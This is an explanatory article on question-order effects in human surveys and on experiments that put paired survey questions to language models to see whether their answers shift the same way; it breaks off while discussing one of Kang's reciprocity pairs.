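# Human Survey Question-Order Effects in Language Models

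## What is a question-order effect, and how is it measured?

A question-order effect is a change in people's answers to a survey question caused by which question came before it. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from a December 2008 poll. Among people who had just given their opinion of President George W. Bush's performance, 88% said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not been asked about Bush first.

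In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Smith counted nearly 100 studies from more than 40 years of such research. He complained that they had repeatedly shown that order effects exist but had explained little about when or why they occur. Researchers have now begun to put survey questions to language models and use the output in place of people's answers. Repeating these experiments on a model is one way to test whether its answers shift as people's do. The order of the answer options within a single question is a separate matter, which Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) examined in 548 telephone experiments in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*.

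### The split-ballot experiment

Order effects are hard to confirm from ordinary polls. In *Why Question Order Changes Poll Results*, Frankovic describes a case from CBS News, where she directed surveys. In January 1995, 20% of respondents had a favourable opinion of Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate. In February, 40% did, although the question was worded the same way. The January question followed several about President Bill Clinton, while the February question followed one about Pat Buchanan, whom only 10% of the public viewed favourably. Frankovic concludes that some people were judging Dole against the person they had just been asked about. She may well be right, but the polls surveyed different people a month apart, so the change could also have come from differences between the samples or from news in the meantime.

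A split-ballot experiment removes both difficulties. Random halves of the sample get different versions of the questionnaire, here two orders of the same questions, and both halves answer during the same days. Because assignment is random, the halves should have the same mix of ages, parties and temperaments, including traits that nobody thought to measure. In its guide, Pew explains that researchers comparing two wordings of a question can assume that randomly assigned groups are essentially identical. A difference between the halves can then come only from the order or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

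Many of these experiments are by-products of routine polling. Moore explains in *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?* that Gallup normally rotates similar questions, so that half the sample hears one first and half hears the other. Rotation spreads the order effect evenly over the questions rather than removing it, and provides the data needed to measure the effect.

### Clinton and Gore, September 1997

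The standard example is a Gallup poll of 1,002 people on 6 and 7 September 1997. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) describes it in detail. Pollsters asked half the sample "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and then asked the same question about Al Gore, Clinton's vice-president. They asked the other half about Gore first.

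| Share answering "yes" | In first position | In second position | Marginal order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% | +7 points |
| Gore | 68% | 60% | −8 points |
| Gore's lead | 18 points | 3 points | |

The last column holds the measure that most of this research relies on. The marginal order effect is the share answering "yes" to a question in second position, minus the share answering "yes" to it in first position:

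marginal order effect of A = P(yes to A, when A comes second) − P(yes to A, when A comes first)

For Clinton that is 57 − 50 = +7 points, and for Gore 60 − 68 = −8 points. Together, the two shifts shrink Gore's lead by 15 points, from 18 to 3.

Each subtraction compares the two halves of the sample, which random assignment made similar. Clinton's 50% comes from the people who were asked about him first, and his 57% from the people who had already answered about Gore. Nobody answered the Clinton question twice, so the poll can't identify which people would have answered differently in the other order.

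If we treat each half as a simple random sample of about 500 people, a 7-point difference between them has a standard error of about 3 points. Both shifts are therefore more than two standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The true effects could easily be a few points larger or smaller than the measured ones.

The figures also depend on which respondents are counted. Wang and Busemeyer reanalysed the poll using only the 879 people who answered yes or no to both questions. Clinton then rises from 53.5% to 58.8% and Gore falls from 76.2% to 66.7%, marginal order effects of +5.3 and −9.5 points. The pattern is the same as in the original figures, but the two sets can't be combined because they cover different respondents.

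### Assimilation and contrast

Survey researchers call a shift in the later answer assimilation if it moves toward the judgment that the earlier question brought to mind, and contrast if it moves away. Clinton's rating rose after people thought about the better-regarded Gore, and Gore's fell after people thought about Clinton, so both shifts count as assimilation.

Pew gives an example of a contrast effect from an October 2003 poll, taken before same-sex marriage was legal across the United States. Among people who had just answered a question about same-sex marriage, 45% favoured legal agreements that would give gay and lesbian couples the rights of married ones, compared with 37% of people who had not. A legal agreement presumably seemed more modest after a question about marriage. Answers to the marriage question did not change significantly with its position, so an order effect can change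 the answers to one question without changing the answers to the other.

Effects in either direction can arise at any point while a person answers. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering into four steps: a person interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and fits the judgment to one of the available answers. An earlier question can interfere with each step by suggesting what the later question is about, making certain beliefs easier to recall, supplying a standard of comparison, or creating pressure to appear consistent.

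In their own experiment on the first step, Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Bill, which few people had heard of. After neutral questions, 12.5% of respondents favoured it. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% did, apparently because they took it for an anti-inflation measure. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, support was 8.8%. Tourangeau and Rasinski prefer the terms "carryover" and "backfire" for the two directions, because the older word "consistency" implies a theory of why the shift happens.

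Question pairs also differ in how the two questions relate. The Clinton and Gore questions are about comparable people, and neither question includes the other. A part-whole pair consists of a specific question and a general question that includes it, such as satisfaction with one's relationship and satisfaction with life as a whole. People may use their earlier answer as evidence for the later one, or leave it out because they have already given it.

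### Moore's four patterns

When a pair of questions is asked in both orders, each question has a marginal order effect, and the signs of the two effects can combine in four ways. According to *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (Blutner and beim Graben, 2014), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described two of these combinations in 1981 and called them consistency and contrast. *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (Moore, 2002) added the other two, additive and subtractive. Moore calls his baseline the non-comparative context, in which a question comes first and respondents don't know that a similar one will follow. In the comparative context, the question comes second, after respondents have been asked about the other object.

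In the table, "lower" and "higher" refer to the share of "yes" answers that each question gets in first position.

| Pattern | Lower question, when second | Higher question, when second | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | rises (+) | falls (−) | narrows |
| Contrast | falls (−) | rises (+) | widens |
| Additive | rises (+) | rises (+) | may go either way |
| Subtractive | falls (−) | falls (−) | may go either way |

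Answers to the Clinton and Gore questions show the consistency pattern. This pattern may come from the even-handedness norm, the rule that two parties in similar positions deserve similar treatment, but we can't tell from the signs alone whether a norm is involved.

Moore's terms partly overlap with assimilation and contrast. In his consistency pattern, both questions show assimilation, and Moreira and Wichert (2017), in *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?*, call the Clinton-Gore result an assimilation effect. In his contrast pattern, both questions show contrast. The additive and subtractive patterns don't correspond consistently to either term. If both percentages rise, the lower one has moved toward the other question's rating and the higher one has moved away from it, which looks like one case of assimilation and one of contrast. But the earlier question may have brought to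 mind something broader than a rating. A question about one group's hostility to another could make people think of bad relations in general, and if the answer to each question rises toward that picture when it is asked second, both shifts are assimilation. Choosing between these readings requires knowing, or guessing, what the first question made people think of.

Authors also disagree about labels. In Pew's 2008 result, people took a darker view of the country right after a question about Bush, who was deeply unpopular by then. Pew classes this as contrast, which it defines as an order that makes responses differ more. Under the definition above, it is assimilation, because responses moved toward the judgment people had just made. The signed marginal order effect is safer to compare across studies because it doesn't depend on which label an author chooses.

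### Percentages and correlations

The marginal order effect is a change in the percentages for a single question. Order can also change the correlation between the answers to two questions, and either change can occur without the other. For example, if asking about marriage first makes happily married people rate their lives a little higher and unhappily married people rate theirs a little lower, the average life rating may stay the same while the correlation between the two answers goes up.

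The Clinton-Gore poll shows nearly the reverse pattern, since the percentages changed by several points between orders but the correlation between the two answers hardly changed. The correlation was 0.57 when Clinton came first and 0.55 when Gore did, calculated from the joint answers that Wang and Busemeyer print, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The share of people whose two answers differed also stayed at about 22% in both orders, which is an instance of a wider regularity called the QQ equality.

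Smith objects that most experiments compare only the overall percentages, and so miss effects that depend on how a person answered the earlier question. He reanalysed an experiment from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, in which six statements about alienation came either before or after a question about confidence in major companies. Among people who agreed with three of the six statements, 33.0% expressed a great deal of confidence when the confidence question came first, and 10.1% when it came after the statements. Among people who agreed with none, the share rose from 40.0% to 51.5%, but those percentages come from groups of 40 and 68 people, too few to rule out chance. The general point doesn't depend on that comparison. Opposite shifts partly cancel in the total, so the marginal order effect can be near zero even when answers shift considerably within groups.

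### A language model as respondent

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text (strictly, each token, which may be a word or a piece of one). To ask it a survey question, a researcher enters the question as text, ending where the answer belongs, and reads off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the researcher can divide 0.60 by their sum, 0.80, and record a "yes" share of 75%. The researcher can also have the model write out its answer many times and count the responses. An earlier question and any answer to it are part of the text, so they can change the probabilities for the next answer.

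The first method keeps only "yes" and "no" answers, so the closest human figures are those that exclude people without an opinion, +5.3 points for Clinton and −9.5 points for Gore.

Many researchers go further and use models as simulated respondents, instructing a model to answer a survey as a described person or population would. They do this largely for practical reasons. A split-ballot poll takes about a thousand interviews, while a model can answer both orders in seconds, and the researcher can repeat the test with any wording. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, calls the practice of reading next-word probabilities as survey responses "convenient and widely used", but warns that it rests on an assumption. In the Gallup poll, 50% means that half of a group of people said yes, whereas in a model it means that one system gives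 two words equal probability. Researchers have to test whether the model's probabilities behave like the poll's percentages.

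## How is a question-order experiment put to a language model?

Pollsters test each question order on a separate random half of a sample because a person who has heard both questions can't hear them for the first time again. A model that a researcher calls directly carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the researcher can give the same model the questionnaire in both orders. The researcher still has to decide how many questions to put in each conversation, because an order effect can appear only if a conversation contains more than one.

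### Three presentation modes

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for giving questionnaires to models, distinguishes three presentation modes. In single-item mode, the model gets each question in a new conversation. In sequential mode, it gets the questions one at a time in the same conversation, with the earlier questions and answers still in the text. In battery mode, it gets all the questions in one prompt and answers them in one response.

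| Presentation mode | Text before answer 1 | Text before answer 2 | Model calls | Input tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item | question 1 | question 2 | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential | question 1 | question 1, answer 1, question 2 | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |
| Battery | both questions | both questions, answer 1 | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min |

The figures for calls, tokens and time come from a run in which Kreutner and colleagues gave 16 questions to Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The call and token counts are for one simulated respondent, and the time is for the whole run of 7,530 respondents, repeated three times.

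Single-item prompting cannot show order effects because no question comes after another. It is still useful as a baseline, equivalent to Moore's non-comparative context.

Sequential prompting comes closest to an interview. The model answers the Clinton question before it receives the Gore question, as a respondent does in a telephone survey. If its answer about Gore differs from the one it gives in a fresh conversation, the Clinton question or the model's answer to it must have caused the difference.

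In a battery, the model reads all the questions before answering any, like a respondent who reads a whole printed questionnaire first. The Gore question is already in the text when the model answers about Clinton. Reversing the order may still change the answers, but the answer to the first question is no longer a baseline for how the model would answer that question alone. A battery could show no difference between the two orders even though each question strongly affects the answer to the other.

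In sequential prompting, the researcher also chooses whose earlier answers go into the history. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses survey participants' real earlier answers to train the model, then replaces them with the model's own answers when the model is used. A researcher can also write the earlier answer into the conversation, regardless of what the model would have said.

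### Does the presentation mode change the answers?

The prompting mode changes the results in every comparison described here, though few of them isolate order. Kreutner and colleagues simulated participants in the American National Election Studies, who rate social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They compared the simulated and real ratings within subgroups of the population using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points ratings would have to move for the two distributions to match. For Llama-3.3-70B, the distance was 14.7 points in single-item mode, 14.2 in sequential mode and 13.6 in battery mode. The best mode depended on the model. The small Gemma-3-4B did best with single items, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model in Kang's experiment, did best with sequential prompting (13.8 points, against 15.2 for single items and 15.6 for the battery). These distances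 may understate the effect of the mode, because two modes can miss the human distribution by the same amount in different directions.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave a 68-item Lithuanian workplace survey to five models, each playing 30 real employees. They presented it in one call, in three calls with one or two questionnaires each, or in twelve calls with one subscale each, so all three formats are batteries of different sizes. Compared with the single call, the three-call version shifted subscale scores by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations on average, depending on the model. With twelve calls, the shift reached 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick.

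These shifts are partly noise. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report a shift of about 0.09 between two identical runs with 100 respondents, which suggests about 0.16 with 30, because noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The smaller shifts are only modestly larger than that, while the shift of 1.26 is far larger. They conclude that splitting the questionnaire makes the simulated person less consistent, because each call repeats the personal profile but not the earlier answers.

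A study of text scoring is closer to an order experiment because it also changes the sequence. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had four OpenAI models score one description of a business venture on ten criteria, each from 0 to 100, with 30 repetitions per condition. Asking for the criteria together instead of separately produced a statistically significant change in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and criterion. Most shifts were under 10 points, and the largest was 15.3 points, in GPT-4o's score for the structure of the summary.

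They then kept the ten criteria in one prompt and rearranged them. All 20 scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed significantly, by up to 12.3 points, but only 9 of the 20 from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did. This is a real order effect within a battery, and it looks weaker in the newer models. But the experiment used only one venture description. Also, when a model gives nearly the same score every time, even a two-point shift can be statistically significant, so the sizes of the shifts are more informative than the number of significant results.

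Long conversations can have a similar influence. *AMEL* (2026) studied models that judge many items in one conversation and found that later verdicts shifted toward whichever verdict had been more common earlier. The average shift was small (0.17 standard deviations), but it was significant in 10 of 12 models. Five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty.

Some researchers want earlier answers to influence later ones. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models predict survey participants' withheld answers from their demographic profile and a few of their real answers. Their method, semantically coherent batching and ordering, puts similar questions into one prompt, with the easier ones first so that their answers can inform the harder ones. They compared it with asking one question per prompt in 48 settings, which combined four large surveys, four models and three amounts of background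 information. Accuracy rose in 46 settings, average error fell in all 48, and prompt tokens per question fell by about 58%. With three real answers per question, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the American National Election Studies rose from 54.8% to 58.4%, a typical gain.

Accuracy fell the most when Li and colleagues grouped the questions at random, and it also fell when they shuffled the order. Neither result can be attributed to question order alone, because questions in a batch share a larger pool of the person's real answers, which should help in any order, and the shuffled version also scrambled those real answers. The method does show that asking questions in a battery can bring simulated answers closer to a person's real ones, so a researcher who avoids order effects by asking every question separately may get less accurate answers.

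### Kang's protocol, step by step

None of these studies asks a pair of survey questions in both orders and measures what happens to each answer. Kang's experiment does. It uses sequential mode and replaces the sampling of answers with a calculation:

1. Ask question A and read the model's probabilities for the two possible answers.
2. Write one of those answers into the conversation as the model's own turn. This is the committed answer. Then ask question B and read its probabilities.
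3. Return to the point just after question A, commit the other answer, and read the probabilities for B again.
4. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that follow it. The four products form the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of answers.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with B first.

In symbols, step 4 is

P(answer a to A, then answer b to B) = P(a to A) × P(b to B, given that a is committed)

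For example, suppose a model answers "yes" to A with probability 0.60, and its probability of answering "yes" to B is 0.90 after a committed "yes" to A and 0.30 after a committed "no".

| | "Yes" to B | "No" to B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to A | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| "No" to A | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 | 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 |

When B comes second, the probability of a "yes" to B is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66. If that probability is 0.50 when B comes first, the marginal order effect for B is +16 percentage points.

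Supplying both answers to question A matters because a model may hardly ever give one of them on its own. If "no" to A has a probability of one in ten thousand, ordinary sampling would almost never show how the model answers B after a "no". With the "no" supplied, we can calculate the probability of each answer to B and multiply it by one in ten thousand.

Kang rules out two shortcuts. Multiplying the single-item probabilities for A and B would assume that the first answer doesn't influence the second, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Pasting the whole exchange into one user message would make the first answer appear to come from the user.

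The calculated probabilities are exact, so they have no sampling error. Kang checked them by having the model generate answers to two of the question pairs, with 200 pairs of answers for each order. The answer frequencies matched the calculated probabilities within the expected margin. The combined probability of all answers other than the two permitted ones never exceeded about two in ten million, so ignoring them had almost no effect.

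### The questions, the framings and the letters

The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba with four billion parameters, small by current standards. Kang gave it 18 question pairs:

- Ten came from real surveys, including the Clinton and Gore questions, with their original wording and answers.
- Three were copies of survey pairs with the names changed. Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, for example, replaced Clinton and Gore. Their purpose was to detect whether the model was reciting results from its training data.
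- Five were new. In one, two equally qualified people apply for a software job; one has a two-year gap in employment and the other has changed jobs five times in six years. The questions ask whether each should get an interview.

Changing the names revealed no general sign of memorised results. Kang had decided in advance to treat marked differences in total order sensitivity between original and copy as a warning if they appeared in at least two of the three matched pairs, and they appeared in only one. Three pairs are too few to settle whether results were memorised, and a model could also know a great deal about Blair.

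All 18 pairs ran under a direct framing, with instructions to answer each of a series of judgment questions with one letter or word and no mention of a survey respondent. The eight pairs with a known survey year also ran under a respondent framing, which asked for the answer of "an average adult American survey respondent" in that year. This makes the model a simulated respondent, but if 57% of Americans would say yes, the average American's answer is arguably just "yes", so following the instruction well could mean putting all the probability on that answer.

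For the 13 pairs based on surveys, Kang replaced the answers with letters, because original answers such as "a few" and "many" are not all single tokens. Each question came with a short key, such as A for "a few" and B for "many". A model may be more likely to choose one letter regardless of its meaning, so Kang ran every lettered pair with both assignments of letters to answers, then converted the results back to the original answers and averaged them. The five new pairs used "yes" and "no" directly.

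### Nearly all the probability on one answer

The procedure passed its technical checks, but the probabilities were a problem because they were often concentrated almost entirely on one answer. Kang calls a question pair saturated if more than half of its readings put over 99% of the probability on one answer. Under the direct framing, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, as were 7 of the 8 under the respondent framing. With a 95% threshold, all 18 pairs were saturated under the direct framing, and the respondent count stayed the same. The respondent framing changed many individual answers, but on the eight shared pairs the proportion of near-certain readings was 79%, compared with 78% under the direct framing.

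Survey researchers measure order effects as shifts in percentages, such as the rise in Clinton's rating from 50% to 57%. That scale doesn't work for a saturated model. Its answer to a question mostly stays at one extreme or jumps to the other, so an earlier question appears to have either no effect or an enormous one.

Measuring changes in the logarithm of the odds, rather than in percentages, recovers some of the lost detail. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. A rise from 50% to 57% multiplies the odds by about 1.33, and so does a rise from 99.90% to 99.92%, which is easy to miss in a table of percentages. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) also uses a committed answer, and measures the change in log odds on 22 open-weight models and 3,600 ordered question pairs. This scale registers small shifts even near certainty, but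 it can't convert them into the percentages of a human poll, and a shift visible only on this scale would almost never change the answer a model gives.

The choice of which letter stood for which answer also affected the measured order effects. For each pair of questions, Kang added the absolute sizes of the two marginal order effects to get a total between 0 and 200 points. Swapping the letters changed this total by more than 30 points in 8 of the 13 lettered pairs. The largest change was for Blair and Brown, where the total was 156 points under one mapping and 5 under the other, even though the questions, their order and the meanings of the answers were the same.

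Averaging the two mappings cancels a bias toward one letter, but the average can mislead. If a model says "yes" with near certainty when "yes" is A, and "no" with near certainty when "yes" is B, the average is 50%, which looks like a divided public even though the model gave two confident, contradictory answers. Papers therefore need to report a saturated model's results separately for each mapping, as Kang's paper does.

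Larger models have some of the same trouble. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a fixed-choice answer from ten open-weight models. It varied the order of the options and whether they appeared as words or as labels such as letters. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement across these versions was only 0.27 when answers were read from the probabilities of the first token, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.74 when the software forced the model to write out one of the permitted answers. That method is more stable but provides less to analyse, because it gives one answer at a time and no probabilities.

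### A spread across people and a probability in one system

Even without saturation, a model's probability would describe one system, whereas a poll percentage describes many people. When 57% of a sample call Clinton honest, most of them may be quite sure, as may most of the 43% who disagree. A perfect simulation of one firmly convinced person would correctly be saturated, but it would be a mistake to read that person's simulated answer as the distribution of a population.

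Sampling a model differs most from surveying people in how pairs of answers are related. People who trust Clinton tend to trust Gore too, and many would do so even if they hadn't been asked about the other man first. Their two answers are correlated because both come from the same person, with the same party and temperament. When a researcher samples repeatedly from one model with one fixed prompt, there is no separate person behind each pair of answers. The runs differ only in the first answer the model gave, so any correlation has to come from that answer's effect on the second. A correlation that resembles the human one could therefore have a different cause.

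Kang considers three ways to obtain more spread in the answers. Repeated sampling is the simplest and the least promising, because it only reproduces the probabilities already in the model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of persona and question, 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations, and in more than 90% of the calls for 80% of them.

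Prompting a model to answer as many different people is closer to running a poll. Differences between personas stand in for differences between respondents, and the researcher can give every persona both orders. But the personas have to differ enough from one another. With 100 personas built from American demographic data, Jang and colleagues found that about 46% of GPT-4o's answers would have had to change to match the distribution in Pew's surveys. The figure fell to 22% when they asked the model to estimate the distribution in a single call, so the model evidently had better information about public opinion than its personas' answers reflected. An estimated distribution can't replace personas in an order experiment, however, because it contains no respondent whose first answer could influence the second.

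Jang and colleagues also reduced the persona method's error by 21% by varying the wording and the order of the options between calls. This may be useful for estimating a total, but it would be risky in an order experiment because part of the spread in the answers would then come from the model's sensitivity to wording and layout rather than from differences of opinion.

Base models, which are trained only to predict text, spread their probability more widely than instruction-tuned models. Jang and colleagues asked models from three families to draw answers at random from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. On average, the base models missed the target by 19 to 20 percentage points and their instruction-tuned versions by 34 to 54. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models reproduce human responses, found that base models are generally more accurate on questions that divide people,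 and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agree. That favours base models for order experiments, since a question on which nearly everyone agrees leaves little room for answers to shift. A base model with a single prompt still does not represent a population, so it would need personas as well. It also has no built-in conversation format, so the researcher has to write the interview as a transcript.

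These results may also help explain why Kang's readings were saturated. Kang lists several possible causes, including instruction tuning, the single-letter answers and strong preferences on particular questions, but did not design the experiment to separate them. Jang and colleagues tested the effect of instruction tuning in OLMo 2, a model family whose developers have released every training stage. The average miss grew with each stage, from 24 points in the base model to 44 after the last. Instruction tuning is therefore a likely cause, but the answer format probably matters too. Camuffo and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" to a yes-or-no question but leaned toward "yes" when they offered it a five-point scale.

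Kang's experiment is a pilot that covers one small model, 18 pairs of English questions and one way of reading answers. The choice of model could matter a good deal. Armstrong found one model, the same Qwen model Kang used, in which changing only the instructions reversed how its internal circuitry used the first answer. Kang also had no human joint distributions for calibration, so the comparison with the original surveys is only qualitative. Wang and Busemeyer print such a distribution for Clinton and Gore, which would allow a direct comparison for at least that pair. Until someone makes that comparison, the experiment can show that order changes this model's answers, often drastically, but not how closely the changes match those in people.

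## Do models show the even-handedness found in human surveys?

In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked roughly 1,200 Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to gather news for their home countries, and whether a communist country such as Russia should let in American reporters. When the question about Communist reporters came first, 37% of people said yes to it, compared with 73% when it followed the question about American reporters. This marginal order effect of +36 points is about five times the size of Clinton's in the Gallup poll. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) uses the result to introduce order effects.

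Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. Klein and colleagues ran it again for a replication project published in 2014, using 36 samples from ten countries and asking about North Korea or another country instead of communist countries in general. The effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the samples, but highly significant when they combined all the samples. Stark and colleagues point out that 28 of the samples had fewer than 150 people, or fewer than 75 for each question order. With groups that small, a shift has to reach about 16 points to be statistically significant.

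### The even-handedness norm

Schuman and Ludwig proposed the usual explanation, a norm of even-handedness, in 1983. People asked only about Communist reporters think about Communists, whom most Americans disliked in 1948. People who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters also compare the two cases. Refusing Communist reporters would deny the other side a right they had just demanded for their own, so they say yes to be fair. The norm should also work in reverse, so people who have just refused entry to Communist reporters should find it harder to insist that Russia admit American ones.

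Schuman and Ludwig extended the even-handedness account to trade restrictions between countries and to money in politics. For money in politics, they used a 1947 Gallup poll that asked whether labor unions should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns and, in a separate question, whether businesses should. Support for business spending was 13.3% when that question came first and 23.6% when it came second. Support for union spending fell from 23.2% when that question came first to 16.3% when it came second.

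Stark and colleagues drew three conditions for the order effect from this account: people must accept the norm, favour one party over the other, and not think of the norm until the second question reminds them of it. The second condition is the easiest to check, because the answers to each question when it is asked first show whether a population prefers one party. If it has no preference, question order should not change the percentages.

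### Unions and businesses in ten countries

To test this, Stark and colleagues put the 1947 questions into surveys between 2013 and 2015. The project covered 25,640 people in 12 countries, all from probability samples, in which participants are chosen at random from the population. Of these people, 21,440 were asked the union and business questions, in 11 samples from ten countries. A second experiment, on abortion, tested a contrast effect.

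The table gives the percentage answering "yes" in first and then in second position. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Sample | Businesses may spend | Change | Unions may spend | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947 | 13.3 → 23.6 | +10.3* | 23.2 → 16.3 | −6.9* |
| United States, 2014 | 37.0 → 43.1 | +6.1* | 43.4 → 37.8 | −5.6* |
| Canada | 17.5 → 23.4 | +5.9* | 24.1 → 18.7 | −5.4* |
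| Netherlands | 9.0 → 13.2 | +4.2* | 13.6 → 14.6 | +1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 19.8 → 25.0 | +5.2* | 27.8 → 25.8 | −2.0 |
| Denmark | 46.1 → 47.8 | +1.7 | 33.0 → 38.2 | +5.2* |
| Taiwan | 20.7 → 19.3 | −1.4 | 9.8 → 15.0 | +5.2* |
| Iceland | 8.6 → 12.9 | +4.3* | 4.3 → 4.2 | −0.1 |
| Germany, first sample | 14.2 → 11.7 | −2.5 | 13.1 → 12.8 | −0.3 |
| Germany, second sample | 12.2 → 11.4 | −0.8 | 11.2 → 12.9 | +1.7 |
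| Norway | 20.6 → 23.4 | +2.8 | 25.0 → 22.8 | −2.2 |
| Sweden | 20.1 → 23.0 | +2.9 | 19.6 → 21.1 | +1.5 |

(For American businesses in 2014, the paper prints a change of 5.1 points, but its own percentages differ by 6.1.)

In seven of the 11 new samples, people significantly preferred one party to the other. They preferred unions in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and businesses in Denmark, Taiwan and Iceland. In six of the seven, support for the less popular party rose significantly when people had already answered about the other one. Denmark and Taiwan are the most persuasive cases because people there preferred businesses, and answering about businesses first raised support for unions. In the four samples without a significant preference, question order made no significant difference.

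Iceland is the exception. Businesses were already more popular than unions there, and their support rose further after the question about unions. This widened the gap, which is the opposite of what even-handedness predicts.

Whether a country meets the condition also depends partly on sample size. Norwegians preferred unions by 4.4 points, almost the same margin as the Dutch (4.6), but the Norwegian sample was about half as large and the preference was not statistically significant. Both Norwegian shifts go in the direction the norm predicts. I would therefore count Norway as inconclusive rather than as a country where the effect was correctly absent.

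Both parties moved significantly only in the United States and Canada. In the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Taiwan, the less popular party gained, but the more popular one did not lose significantly. People there seem to have been more willing to extend a permission from one party to the other than to extend a refusal.

### Education and national culture

The third condition suggests that better-educated people should show a weaker order effect, because they might think of the norm during the first question without a reminder. Stark and colleagues ran 44 tests of this prediction across the samples and found two significant results, about as many as chance would produce. This also makes it less likely that the effect was smaller in 1980 because Americans had become better educated. Narayan and Krosnick had earlier analyzed four experiments and found stronger effects among less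 educated people, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

Culture appeared to matter more. The shift in support for business spending was larger in more individualist countries, with a correlation of 0.82. Earlier research had suggested larger effects in collectivist cultures, because it found the norm to be stronger in Asian countries than in Western ones. Stark and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist cultures may have the norm in mind from the start, so the second question adds nothing.

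That explanation is possible, but the correlation covers only eight countries, none of them in Asia. It arises largely because people preferred unions in the English-speaking countries and the Netherlands but not in northern Europe, so it may reflect opinions of unions more than fairness. Six of the 11 cultural measures correlated significantly with the business shift, and none did with the union shift.

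Order hardly affected comparisons between countries. National support for business spending when the question came first had a correlation of 0.97 with support when it came second. For union spending, the correlation was 0.95. A researcher who only wanted to know which countries were more permissive could have used either order.

### Three reciprocity pairs in one model

Kang's experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 appears to be the only published test of such pairs on a language model. Kang classes three of the 18 pairs as "reciprocity". All three come from human surveys and were saturated under the direct framing.

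The table gives the marginal order effects in percentage points, averaged over both label mappings. The last two columns give the sum of the two effects, ignoring their signs, for each mapping.

| Pair | Effect on A | Effect on B | Sum, first mapping | Sum, second mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-05 (Cold War) | 0 | −73 | 96 | 50 |
| s1-07 | −39 | +39 | 136 | 19 |
| s1-11 (2008) | −35 | −40 | 146 | 3 |

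If a model followed the even-handedness norm, support for the less favoured party would rise, support for the more favoured one would fall, or both. Each of the three pairs showed a different combination of changes.

#### The Cold War pair

In s1-05, the model received a note before the first question saying that the question came from a Cold War survey. The answer to one question then fell by 73 points when that question came second, while the answer to the other did not change. Kang's paper labels the questions only A and B and leaves their wording to a separate data file. Without that wording, readers can't tell which party lost the 73 points or compare the result directly with the answers Americans gave in 1948.

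The published figures still allow a narrower comparison. Kang reports that the two answers differed 73 points more often when B came first. The chance of differing answers equals the chance of "yes" to A plus the chance of "yes" to B, minus twice the chance of "yes" to both. Between the two orders, A's share stayed the same and B's changed by 73 points, which accounts for the whole difference, so the chance of "yes" to both must have been the same in both orders.

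This limits A's share of "yes" to at most 27% when B comes first. If B's share of "yes" is *w* in second position, it is *w* + 73% in first position. The chance of "yes" to both is at most *w*. When B comes first, the chance of "yes" to A and "no" to B is at most 27% − *w*, because that is the total chance of "no" to B. The two limits add up to 27%.

Question A was the less favoured, with at most 27% "yes" in either order. Question B, the more favoured, had at least 73% "yes" when asked first and at most 27% when asked second. The model said "yes" to B less often after A, but did not say "yes" to A more often after B.

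This differs from the human results whichever party B is. In 1948 the less favoured party gained 36 points. In the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Taiwan, only the less favoured party moved significantly. In the model, only a refusal carried over to the other question. The drop was about 96 points under one letter mapping and 50 under the other.

#### The pair in which the second answer matched the first

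In s1-07 the two effects are equal and opposite, which is Moore's consistency pattern and what even-handedness predicts. Kang gives the full joint distribution:

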